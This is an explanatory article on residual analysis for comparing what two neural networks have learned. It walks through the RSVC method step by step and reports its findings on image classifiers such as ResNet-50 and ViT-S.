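# Residual analysis for comparing what two models have learned

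## What it means for one model to predict another

Residual analysis compares two trained neural networks by predicting one network's internal responses from the other's and then examining the inputs where the prediction is wrong. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) applies this to two image classifiers, using a vision transformer to predict how strongly a ResNet responds to hands lifting a barbell. The predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of hands.

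Both networks sort photographs into the same thousand categories with similar accuracy (81.3% and 79.8%). The prediction errors suggest a difference that the accuracies don't show: the ResNet's internals contain some information about hands on a bar that a simple formula could not recover from the transformer's.

### Activations and the fitted map

A neural network processes an input in stages, called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number per input, called its activation. A unit late in an image classifier might output a number near zero for most photographs and a large number for photographs with wheels in them. A layer of 500 units turns a photograph into a list of 500 numbers, called the layer's representation of the photograph. The lists for many photographs form a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit.

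When two networks process the same photographs, their activations form two tables with one row per photograph and one column per unit. Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of units. This is why *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) uses statistics to compare them.

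Linear regression connects the tables through those shared rows. Take one quantity $y$ from the first network, such as the activation of a single unit, and write $y_i$ for its value on photograph $i$. Write $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{id}$ for the activations of the second network's $d$ units on the same photograph. Regression finds the constant $b$ and the weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ for which

$$\hat{y}_i = b + w_1 a_{i1} + \dots + w_d a_{id}$$

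comes closest to $y_i$, counting closeness as the squared error summed over all photographs. The network that supplies $y$ is the reference model. The network that supplies the activations on the right-hand side is the predicting model. The weights and the constant make up the fitted map, which belongs to neither network: a researcher estimates it afterwards from examples, and it plays no part in how either network classifies anything.

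Two numbers commonly summarise how good the predictions are. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether true and predicted values rise and fall together. It ignores scale, so predictions exactly half the size of the true values still correlate perfectly with them. Explained variance, or $R^2$, does depend on scale:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

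Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and an $R^2$ of 0 means the fitted map does no better than guessing the average every time.

Neither number means much when computed on the photographs used to fit the map. A regression with as many weights as examples can usually reproduce any target exactly, including its noise. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves a general form of this problem for similarity scores that are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of a network's units. Barring redundant units, such a score gives the same result for every representation with at least as many units as there are examples. Layers with thousands of units are common, so the problem can arise in practice. The remedy is to fit the map on one set of inputs and evaluate it on another, the held-out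 data.

### The residual and its sign

For one input, the residual is the reference model's true value minus the predicted value:

$$e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$$

Suppose the ResNet's response to a photograph is 0.9 and the fitted map predicts 0.3. The map under-predicts, and the residual is +0.6. If the response is 0.1 and the prediction is 0.5, the map over-predicts, and the residual is −0.4. In the barbell case, the photographs of hands have positive residuals and the photographs of weight plates have negative ones.

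It is tempting to read an over-prediction as the vision transformer reacting too strongly to weight plates. But the transformer made no estimate of the ResNet's response. It supplied activations, and the fitted map converted them into a number that was too high. (The word also has nothing to do with the name ResNet, short for "residual network", where it refers to connections that carry a layer's input around the layer.)

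Computing $R^2$ involves squaring and summing the residuals, which discards each residual's sign and which photograph it came from. Two fitted maps can both have an $R^2$ of 0.6 even if one has small errors on every photograph and the other has large errors on hands but is nearly right on everything else. Sorting the individual residuals distinguishes the two cases.

### Prediction has a direction

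Swapping which model predicts the other produces a different regression, and often a different answer. One cause is loss of information. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with $y = x^2$ in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. If $x$ is 3, then $y$ must be 9, but if $y$ is 9, then $x$ could be 3 or −3. Within a network, a layer's input is always enough to predict its output, because the layer computes one from the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) note in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that predicting the input from the output is likely to fail, because many layers permanently discard information.

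The form of the map is another cause, and it can work against the first. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) contains a small worked case. Let $X$ be a random number from the standard bell curve, let the first representation be $(X, 0)$, and let the second be $(X, M(X^2 - 1))$ for some constant $M$. The second follows entirely from the first, so it holds no new information. Yet a linear map from the second to the first has an $R^2$ of 1, while a linear map from the first to the second manages only

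$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 2M^2}$$

which is a third when $M$ is 1 and about 5% when $M$ is 3. A linear formula can copy $X$ but cannot square it, and the squared part accounts for $2M^2$ of the second representation's total variance of $1 + 2M^2$. A poor prediction may therefore mean that information is missing, or only that it is there in a form a linear map cannot use.

Real models show this kind of asymmetry. Acevedo and colleagues gave English sentences to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. For each sentence, they found the nearest neighbour in one model's representation and checked how that neighbour ranked by distance in the other's, without using regression. DeepSeek's neighbours predicted Llama's better than the reverse. *Reverse Predictivity*, a study of the macaque visual cortex, reports a starker asymmetry between models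 and neurons. Models that explain about half the variance in neural responses often contain units that the neurons cannot predict, whereas predictions between monkeys work equally well in both directions.

Some of that gap seems to reflect how many independent directions a model's activations occupy. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed how models spread variance across directions. The models' effective number of dimensions fell, prediction from neurons to models improved substantially, and prediction from models to neurons got modestly worse. The residual from predicting one way is therefore a poor guide to the residual from predicting the other way, and a full comparison needs a map fitted each way.

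### Equal accuracy, different representations

Two models can be similar in their outputs or in their representations, which Almudévar and Ortega call functional and representational similarity. They show that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but not the reverse. If two representations hold exactly the same information about the input, they support the same performance on any task that depends on the input alone. But two networks can solve the same task while discarding different irrelevant details, so their representations can differ.

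Two networks can behave identically even when their activations differ. Kornblith and colleagues note that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the network's output unchanged. This difference does not appear in the residuals of a linear regression, because the fitted map can account for the matrix. Apart from noise and imperfect fitting, the residuals contain only differences that no linear map can remove.

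In a more ordinary case, Kondapaneni and colleagues studied two vision transformers of the same design and size that had different early training. One was first trained with DINO, in which a network learns to match a second network's output on altered versions of the same picture. The other was first trained with MAE, in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. After further training on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, each classified 71.2% of the test photographs correctly. The two models are therefore equal on the usual measure of quality, though they may have been wrong about different birds.

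Their internals did differ. The researchers extracted concepts, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations, from each model and predicted them from the other model's activations. The average correlation between true and predicted values was 0.80. It was 0.89 between two DINO models that differed only in the random seed of the bird training, so chance in that last stage of training does not fully explain why the first correlation fell short of 1. One of the DINO model's concepts corresponded to the tail of a blue jay. Predictions of this concept from the MAE model's activations were too low for photographs of tails and too high for photographs with no evident theme.

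One model can also predict another well when the two behave differently, so a good prediction is weak evidence that they will behave alike. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines deep linear networks, simplified models in which every layer only multiplies and adds. On average, $R^2$ was only slightly higher between networks that compute the same function than between networks that compute different ones. It depended far more on whether the representations were specific to the task.

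### Similarity as a single number

Most methods for comparing representations reduce the two tables of activations to one score. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the first network's units and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions are left. The score is usually the mean of these correlations or of their squares, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

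Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, starts from pairs of inputs instead. Within each network separately, it measures how similar every photograph's activations are to every other photograph's. It then measures how well the two resulting grids of similarities agree. For activation tables $X$ and $Y$ with the column averages subtracted, the linear version is

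$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a later survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts CKA among the most widely used measures.

CKA deserves its popularity for some purposes. It is a better first choice than linear regression for finding which layers of two networks resemble each other. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different random starting points and used each measure to match every layer with its counterpart in another network. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation.

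But a CKA of 0.8 does not identify the photographs or features on which two models differ, because the formula sums over all of them. The sum gives more weight to directions with more variance, so a pattern that occurs in only a handful of barbell photographs barely affects the score. The score is also the same in both directions. Acevedo and colleagues built artificial data in which one representation was a noisy, degraded copy of the other; CKA registered the degradation but could not show which was the copy. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that CCA and CKA give a coarse view and do not identify which features two systems share. Nor does an $R^2$ reported without its residuals identify where two models differ.

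### From single units to concepts

The regression approach goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015). They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They first tried to match individual units across networks. The share of one network's units that had no partner in another network correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer and 92% in the fourth.

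Li and colleagues then relaxed the search by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero (the lasso). On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict one unit reasonably well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

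In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) used neurons in place of the reference network. Their data were recordings from 88 neurons in area V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex, two regions of the macaque visual system, made while monkeys viewed 2,560 images. They fitted a linear map from a network's activations to each neuron on some of the images, computed the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the rest, and took the median over neurons. They noted that such a measure can favour one model over another even when the models' outputs are identical. However, they wanted to rank models, which requires only the score.

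Inspecting the errors unit by unit would have been hard in any case. A layer can have thousands of units, and many of them respond to no single thing that a person could name. Dictionary learning offers a shorter list of targets. It splits each input's activations into a sum of a few recurring patterns, each present in some amount, much as a recipe lists ingredients and quantities. In symbols,

$$A \approx UW$$

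where $A$ is the table of activations, each row of $W$ is one pattern, and each row of $U$ holds the amounts for one input. The patterns are the concepts and the amounts are the concept coefficients. The algorithm attaches no names to the patterns. A person looks at the images with the largest coefficients for a concept and judges what they have in common: sky, a blue jay's tail, hands on a bar. Sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that do the same job with a much larger dictionary and only a few active entries per input, have become the default tool for this, as Dhimoila and colleagues report.

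Kondapaneni and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2025. They kept the predicting model's raw activations as inputs but used the reference model's concept coefficients as targets, with ten concepts for each image category. Each residual therefore relates to a pattern that a person can look at.

Ten patterns only approximate a model's activations. The error varies from model to model, and Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of their similarity scores. As a baseline, they also predicted each model's concepts from its own activations. These predictions were much better than those between models but still imperfect, so part of a residual can come from how the concept was extracted and be unrelated to the other model.

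## How the residual is computed, step by step

The barbell example uses a procedure called RSVC, short for the paper's title. Kondapaneni and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. RSVC compares two image classifiers one category at a time, and each classifier takes a turn as the reference model. In the barbell example, the reference model is ResNet-50 and the predicting model is ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

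### From photographs to patches

RSVC begins with photographs that a model has classified as barbells, rightly or wrongly. This rule comes from *CRAFT* (2022), a method by Fel, Picard and colleagues for extracting concepts from a single classifier. They argue that the goal is to understand the model, not how people labelled the data, so using only correctly classified photographs could hide biases and failures. Kondapaneni and colleagues use 100 photographs per model.

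A gym photograph can contain bars, plates, hands and floor, and one list of activations for the whole scene would mix them together. RSVC therefore scales each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and takes 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels, some of which overlap. It then enlarges each patch to the network's normal input size and runs it through the network. The networks can handle these close-ups because their training included cropped pictures. An older method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the rest of the frame with a constant value. Fel and colleagues avoided this because the filler can introduce artefacts.

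From this point on, an input is a patch, and 100 photographs supply 1,600 of them.

The activations come from the layer just before the classifier's output. In a ResNet, that layer has a grid of activations for different regions of the patch. RSVC averages over the grid, so the position of a hand within the patch matters little. A vision transformer has one list of activations for each small tile of the patch, plus an extra list called the class token, which it uses to compute the category. RSVC uses the class token. Either way, each patch becomes one row in the table of activations $A$.

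### Ten concepts per category

RSVC next splits the reference model's table into ten concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The algorithm searches for the two tables that solve

$$\min_{U,\,W} \lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with } U \ge 0 \text{ and } W \ge 0$$

For 1,600 patches and a layer of $d$ units, $U$ has 1,600 rows and 10 columns, and $W$ has 10 rows and $d$ columns. Since no entry is negative, the algorithm can represent a patch as a sum of concepts, such as hands plus bar, but not as one concept minus another, such as gym minus plates.

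This restriction suits a ResNet, whose activations in that layer are never negative. A transformer's activations can be negative, so for transformers RSVC uses semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative entries in $W$ but not in $U$. For both kinds of model, a coefficient of zero therefore means that the concept is absent.

NMF is a compromise between two common techniques, K-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). K-means assigns each patch to exactly one concept, which is too crude for a patch with both hands and a bar in it. PCA reconstructs the activations as accurately as any method can with ten patterns, but it forces the patterns to be at right angles to each other and lets them cancel out. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared all three on ten ImageNet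 categories. For a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with K-means. The paper also measured how much the concepts changed when they were extracted from different subsets of the data. PCA scored 0.38, NMF 0.14 and K-means 0.08, where lower is more stable. NMF was therefore slightly less accurate than PCA, but its concepts were much more likely to reappear in a new sample.

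The later steps of RSVC don't require NMF specifically, so a sparse autoencoder could replace it. The number of concepts, ten, is also a choice. Using more concepts reconstructs the activations better but takes longer to process. When Kondapaneni and colleagues used more, the number of concepts that the other model predicted poorly also grew disproportionately.

Some of the ten concepts mean nothing to a person looking at the patches. CRAFT addresses this by taking the 10% of patches with the highest coefficients for such a concept and factorising their activations again in an earlier layer, where the network may still separate things that it later merges. RSVC omits this step, though Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that adding it could produce more comparisons that people can interpret.

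### One set of patches for both models

ResNet-50 and ViT-S each start with the photographs they classify as barbells, and the two collections are not identical. The regression requires the same inputs for both models, so RSVC pools the collections and runs every patch through both models.

The reference model's concepts, which are the rows of $W$, stay as they were. What RSVC recomputes is how strongly each patch in the pool expresses them. For a patch with activations $a$, it solves

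$$\min_{u \ge 0} \lVert a - uW \rVert^2$$

This is non-negative least squares, which finds the ten amounts, none below zero, whose mixture comes closest to $a$. The amounts for each pooled patch form one row of a new table $U$. Each column of $U$ is a target for the regression.

This step does not use the predicting model's own concepts, although RSVC has extracted them too for the comparison in the other direction. When Kondapaneni and colleagues want a quick comparison of many layers, they use a simpler method, correlating the two models' concept columns directly and keeping the best match for each. This can miss shared information. Suppose one model's factorisation combines a dog's ears and snout into one concept, while the other's has a separate concept for each. Neither of the separate concepts correlates well with the combined one, even though both models represent both features. Li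 and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen with individual units. One network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces and another network five, which would leave one unit without a match.

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish between two standards. Translation means a formula can convert one model's representation into the other's, and concept consistency means the models' concepts match one to one. In their experiments, training for either did not reliably produce the other. RSVC's regression is closer to translation because it requires only that the reference model's concept be recoverable from the predicting model's activations. The predicting model doesn't need a matching concept of its own.

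### Fitting the map

RSVC fits a separate map for each concept. Write $u_i$ for the reference model's coefficient on patch $i$, and $a_{ij}$ for the activation of the predicting model's unit $j$ on that patch. The weights $\beta_j$ of the fitted map solve

$$\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( u_i - \sum_j a_{ij} \beta_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

RSVC fits the map by minimizing the squared error plus a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Before fitting, it rescales the target and every unit to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations and the map needs no constant term.

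Kondapaneni and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The effect is easiest to see with a single unit whose correlation with the target is $r$. After rescaling, the objective is $1 - 2r\beta + \beta^2 + \lambda|\beta|$. When $r$ is positive, the minimum is at $\beta = r - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. A penalty of 0.1 therefore lowers the weight by 0.05 and discards a unit whose correlation is 0.05 or less. With many units the calculation is more complicated, but the effect is similar.

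The penalty matters because data can be scarce. A category supplies 5 to 200 photographs for the regression, or 80 to 3,200 patches. Eighty patches are fewer than the units in any of the layers the researchers compared, so an unpenalised regression could fit the noise. The researchers tried several penalties on 200 ImageNet categories, and a penalty as large as 0.5 set more weights to zero and made the predictions worse, so a poor prediction can come partly from the penalty.

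RSVC fits each map five times, each time on a different, equal-sized portion of the patches, and averages the five sets of weights. The averaged map is less sensitive to a few odd patches. It is also less sparse than any single fit, because a unit normally keeps some weight if at least one of the five fits gave it a nonzero weight.

Finally, RSVC applies the averaged map to patches from the dataset's validation or test images, which weren't used to train the regression or either network. It reverses the rescaling so that the predictions are in the same units as the true coefficients, then subtracts them from the true coefficients to get the residuals.

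The researchers also use the map to find which of the predicting model's units matter most for a prediction. They shuffle one unit's activations among the patches and measure how much worse the predictions become. They can then look at the pictures that activate the most important units to see which features the map uses.

### Cross-model and same-model similarity

A concept's cross-model concept similarity is the Pearson correlation between its true and predicted coefficients over the held-out patches. Each concept has one such score, which applies to one direction of prediction. Kondapaneni and colleagues also computed Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the patches, but left it out of their results because it was nearly the same as the Pearson correlation.

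Same-model concept similarity is the baseline score, obtained by predicting a model's concepts from its own activations. It falls short of 1. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute the gap to reconstruction error, the part of the activations that ten concepts fail to capture. The requirement that coefficients be non-negative must contribute too. Without that constraint, least-squares coefficients would be a linear function of the activations, and a linear map could reproduce them exactly, however large the reconstruction error. The constraint stops a coefficient at zero when it would have gone negative, or forces the others to adjust, so no single linear formula covers every case. The lasso penalty and the limited number of patches add further error.

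Same-model similarity is the right baseline because none of these problems depends on the predicting model. Suppose a concept has a cross-model similarity of 0.5. If its same-model similarity is 0.95, the concept is easy to predict from the reference model's activations but not from the other model's. If its same-model similarity is 0.55, the concept is hard to predict even from the reference model's own activations, so the cross-model score of 0.5 is hardly evidence of a difference between the models.

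### Six patches worked by hand

An invented example with six patches shows how the residuals separate two features. Three of the patches show hands on a bar. The reference model's concept coefficient $u$ is 1 for those three and 0 for the rest. The predicting model has only one feature, $p$, which is 1 if weight plates are visible and 0 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example omits the penalty and evaluates the map on the patches used to fit it.

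Both $u$ and $p$ average ½. Their covariance is 1/12 and the variance of $p$ is ¼, so the slope is 1/3. The constant is ½ − (1/3 × ½) = 1/3. The fitted map is therefore

$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{p}{3}$$

| Patch | Hands on bar ($u$) | Plates visible ($p$) | Prediction ($\hat{u}$) | Residual ($u - \hat{u}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
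| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The correlation between $u$ and $\hat{u}$, which would be the cross-model similarity, is 1/3. It indicates a poor match without showing why, but the extreme residuals hint at the reason. The regression under-predicts most on patch 3, which has hands and no plates, and over-predicts most on patch 4, which has plates and no hands. Plates usually accompany hands in this tiny collection, so the regression uses plates as a proxy for hands, which fails on patches that have only one of the two.

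If we remove patches 3 and 4, the difference disappears. In the remaining four patches, plates are visible exactly when hands are on the bar, so the map predicts every coefficient perfectly and the correlation is 1, even though the predicting model still has no feature for hands. Residuals can expose a missing feature only if some images contain it without the features that usually occur with it, or contain those features without it.

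Adding the penalty of 0.1 changes little here. The slope drops from 0.333 to 0.283, and the two largest residuals shrink from 0.667 to 0.642, while the other four grow from 0.333 to 0.358. The order of the patches and the correlation stay the same.

### Three collages

Real categories have too many patches for a table like this, so RSVC shows a person three collages for each concept. The first contains the patches with the largest true coefficients, which show what the concept is. The second contains those with the largest positive residuals, where the map under-predicts, and the third contains those with the most negative residuals, where it over-predicts. Each collage has nine or ten patches, with at most one from any photograph to keep near-copies from filling it.

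The two residual collages exclude the ten strongest patches by true value. Otherwise, the collage of under-predictions could largely repeat the collage of strongest patches. An imperfect regression predicts values closer to the average than the true ones, so the strongest patches tend to have positive residuals whatever they show. In the six-patch example, all three patches with hands are under-predicted.

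Concept methods for a single model, such as CRAFT, show only the patches with the largest coefficients. This can mislead when comparing two models, because two sets of coefficients can share their top ten patches and be unrelated on the other thousand. The regression makes agreement on the top patches more likely. It minimizes squared error, which gives large errors the most weight, and the patches with the largest coefficients have the most potential for large errors.

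A later experiment by the same researchers shows that the images with the largest coefficients can miss differences between models. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to tell apart handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared the network after one pass through the data (94% accurate) with the same network after five (98% accurate). They extracted three concepts from each version with NMF and displayed the images with the largest coefficients. The two sets of images were practically indistinguishable. The versions differed in the smaller, noisier coefficients, on digits that the weaker version classified with less confidence, and a display of the largest coefficients leaves these out.

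The next step is to describe in words how the collages differ. Kondapaneni and colleagues wrote their own descriptions, then tried using ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text. They asked it for one sentence on each of two collages, one on what the collages have in common and one on how they differ. They also asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the collages differ in meaning, with a few words of explanation. They gave similarities as much room as differences to avoid pushing ChatGPT-4o towards finding a contrast.

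For the barbell concept, ChatGPT-4o was given one collage of the strongest true patches and another of the over-predictions. It described the first as people lifting weights and the second as gym equipment with fewer people, which is close to what the researchers had written. ChatGPT-4o never received the under-predictions, so its answer describes where the fitted map over-predicts the concept but not which examples of the concept the map misses. Any verbal reading of the collages, including a person's, calls for caution, for reasons given later.

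### The replacement test

A concept can have a low similarity score because the map errs on patches where the concept hardly affects the reference model's decision. The replacement test checks whether the errors matter. It puts the predicted coefficients into the reference model in place of the true ones and looks for changes in the output. For one concept, numbered $k$, it runs as follows:

1. Copy the reference model's table of true coefficients, $U$.
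2. Overwrite column $k$ with the coefficients predicted from the other model's activations, and leave the other nine columns alone.
3. Multiply the altered table by $W$ to rebuild the reference model's activations.
4. Feed these activations to the reference model's final layer, which turns them into a score for each category, and record the scores and the winning category.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with coefficients predicted from the reference model's own activations, and compare the two sets of results.

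Step 5 plays the same role as same-model similarity. Comparing the two replacements removes most of the error they share and leaves mainly the effect of using a different model's activations.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compare the two sets of rebuilt activations in three ways: the distance between them, the difference between the category scores they produce, and the share of patches with the same top-scoring category. For the scores they use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of category probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The distance between activations is the least informative of the three, because it would be just as large for a concept with no influence on the final layer. Only column $k$ changes, so for each patch the distance is the gap between the two predicted coefficients multiplied by the length of the concept's row in $W$.

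In the six-patch example, suppose the hands concept adds 3 points to the barbell score for each unit of its coefficient, and everything else in the activations puts a rival category, dumbbell, 1.5 points ahead. Suppose the reference model's own activations predict the concept perfectly. With the true coefficients, patches 1 to 3 are classified as barbells and patches 4 to 6 as dumbbells, each by 1.5 points. With coefficients predicted from plates, the concept adds 2 points to patches 1, 2 and 4 and 1 point to the rest. Patches 3 and 4, which have the largest residuals in absolute value, change category. Patch 3 is now classified as a dumbbell and patch 4 as a barbell, while the other four keep their category.

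If the concept added only 0.3 points per unit, all six patches would count as dumbbells with either set of coefficients. The residuals and the correlation of 1/3 would stay the same, but they would not affect the decisions.

A changed category shows that the reference model's output depends on information that the fitted map did not supply. It does not show that the predicting model, ViT-S, would misclassify the patch, because the test does not use ViT-S's own decisions and ViT-S may recognise barbells by other means.

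### How much a concept matters

The 3 points per unit in the example stand for a concept's influence on the model's decisions, which RSVC has to measure. A concept can account for much of a model's activations without influencing its decisions. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. A network's activations may register the grass even if recognising the dog does not depend on it. They adapted several techniques for measuring influence to apply to concepts, and RSVC uses the one based on integrated gradients.

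The technique was originally a way to divide a network's output among the pixels of a picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it using a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the picture. Along the path, the technique measures how steeply the output rises with each pixel and adds up the results. The pixels' shares sum to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, a property called completeness.

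For concepts, the coefficients take the place of pixels, and the baseline is a patch with all coefficients at zero. Let $g$ be the output for the category in question, as a function of the rebuilt activations. The importance of concept $k$ for a patch with coefficients $u$ is

$$\varphi_k(u) = u_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, g(\alpha u W)}{\partial u_k} \, d\alpha$$

where the derivative is the slope of $g$ with respect to the $k$-th coefficient at the point $\alpha u$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all ten coefficients rise together from zero to their actual values. The integral is the average slope along the way, which RSVC approximates with 30 steps. Multiplying by $u_k$ gives the concept's share of the output, and RSVC combines the shares into one importance value per concept and category.

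If $g$ is a plain weighted sum of the activations, the slope is the same everywhere and no averaging is necessary. With $w_k$ for the concept's row in $W$ and $c$ for the category's weights in the final layer, the formula reduces to

$$\varphi_k(u) = u_k \, (w_k \cdot c)$$

In the invented example, $w_k \cdot c$ is 3, so the importance of the hands concept is 3 for the patches with hands and 0 for the others. The barbell score would fall by the same amount if the coefficient dropped to zero. When the output is a probability instead of a raw score, the slope changes along the path, so the 30 steps are needed. Fel and colleagues proved that, for raw scores and concepts from the layer just before the output, integrated gradients ranks the concepts in the best possible order for a removal test. This test deletes concepts from the most important down and measures how fast the score falls.

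The first concepts to look at are those with high importance and low cross-model similarity, such as the barbell concept. These influence the reference model's decisions and are hard to recover from the other model.

### Computing time

Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories took 19 hours and 36 minutes on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090. Ten concepts per category from each model gave 20,000 regression targets. Each target required five regressions between models and five for the same-model baseline, for a total of 200,000.

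Kondapaneni and colleagues report that fitting the regressions took two and a half hours and evaluating them took 38 minutes. Computing concept importance took eleven and a half hours, and correlating concepts across all layers took four. Someone who wanted only the last layer's residuals could skip the importance and correlation steps and finish in a little over four hours. That estimate includes about an hour for extracting activations and concepts, but the listed extraction times cover only ResNet-50.

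The public code repository for *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC)* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) has scripts for the two-ResNet comparison and for a test with an artificial concept. It lists the remaining comparisons, including the barbell pair (ResNet-50 and ViT-S), as still to be added.

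## What the experiments on image classifiers found

### A planted difference

A method like RSVC is hard to check because nobody knows in advance how two real models differ. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore first tested it on a difference they had created themselves. They trained two ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch on NABirds photographs, some of which had a pink square, 20 pixels on each side, pasted at a random position. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of the Common Eider, a sea duck, so it helped to identify the species. For the other, it appeared on half of all photographs regardless of species, so it didn't help.

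At test time, every photograph of a Common Eider had the square, so a method that worked on whole photographs could not separate the square from the duck. RSVC can because it works on patches, and only some of a photograph's patches contain the square.

One of the first network's concepts for the Common Eider responded to the square. The cross-model similarity of this concept was about zero with the first network as the reference model and the other as the predicting model. The under-predicted patches contained the square, and the over-predicted ones showed background.

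The square's score of zero is informative because two other concepts from the same network, one for the duck's black and white plumage and one for water, had very high similarity. The change in training therefore affected the square's score but not theirs.

This was an easy test, though, because a pink square looks like nothing else in a bird photograph and the training strongly pushed one network to discard it. The experiment shows that RSVC can find a stark difference, but differences between real models are often matters of degree, and it doesn't show how small a difference RSVC can find. Both networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of about 34%, which made their concepts noisier.

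### Six concepts that were hard to predict

Ordinary models have no planted answer to check against, so the results depend on interpreting image collages. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe six concepts that the other model's activations predicted poorly. The predicting model seems to lack three of these concepts, merge one with something else, and have only separate pieces of the other two.

| Category | Reference model | Predicting model | Reference model's concept | Apparent difference |
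|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbell | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | Hands lifting a barbell | Missing |
| Strawberry | ViT-S | ResNet-50 | Mixed fruit, including strawberries | Missing |
| Blue jay | DINO | MAE | The tail | Missing |
| Grey whale | ViT-L | ViT-S | Whales lying level at the surface | Merged with breaching whales |
| Rugby ball | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | A player's arms together with the ball | Split into pieces |
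| Volleyball | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | Players in action at the net | Split into pieces |

In the barbell case, the ResNet-50 patches with the largest coefficients show hands and arms lifting barbells. Many also show the upright posts of a squat rack, the frame that holds the bar between lifts. The map fitted to ViT-S's activations under-predicted patches with hands, people and squat racks, and over-predicted patches that were mostly weight plates or other gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S probably has no feature for hands lifting weights. It does seem to have features for gym equipment, which the map used as a rough substitute.

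The squat racks make the concept harder to name because they appear among both the strongest patches and the under-predicted ones. ResNet-50 may be responding to a person lifting at a rack rather than to hands in particular.

In the strawberry case, the same two networks swap roles. ViT-S has a concept for strawberries mixed with other fruit, which a linear map from ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce. The map over-predicted the concept on patches that showed strawberries alone. The researchers suggest that ResNet-50 ignores mixed fruit entirely. Each network therefore has at least one concept that a linear map could not recover from the other, so neither representation is simply a richer version of the other.

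The third concept that seems to be missing is the blue jay's tail. The over-predicted patches had no evident theme, whereas in the barbell case they showed weight plates. This may be because the MAE model had no related feature for the map to use as a substitute.

For grey whales, the reference model was ViT-L, a larger version of ViT-S. One of its concepts responds to whales surfacing parallel to the water. The map from ViT-S predicted too weak a response to pictures of a whale's back and horizontal views of its eye, and too strong a response to whales raising their heads or tails out of the water. ViT-L separates calm whales from breaching ones, which ViT-S seems to treat alike.

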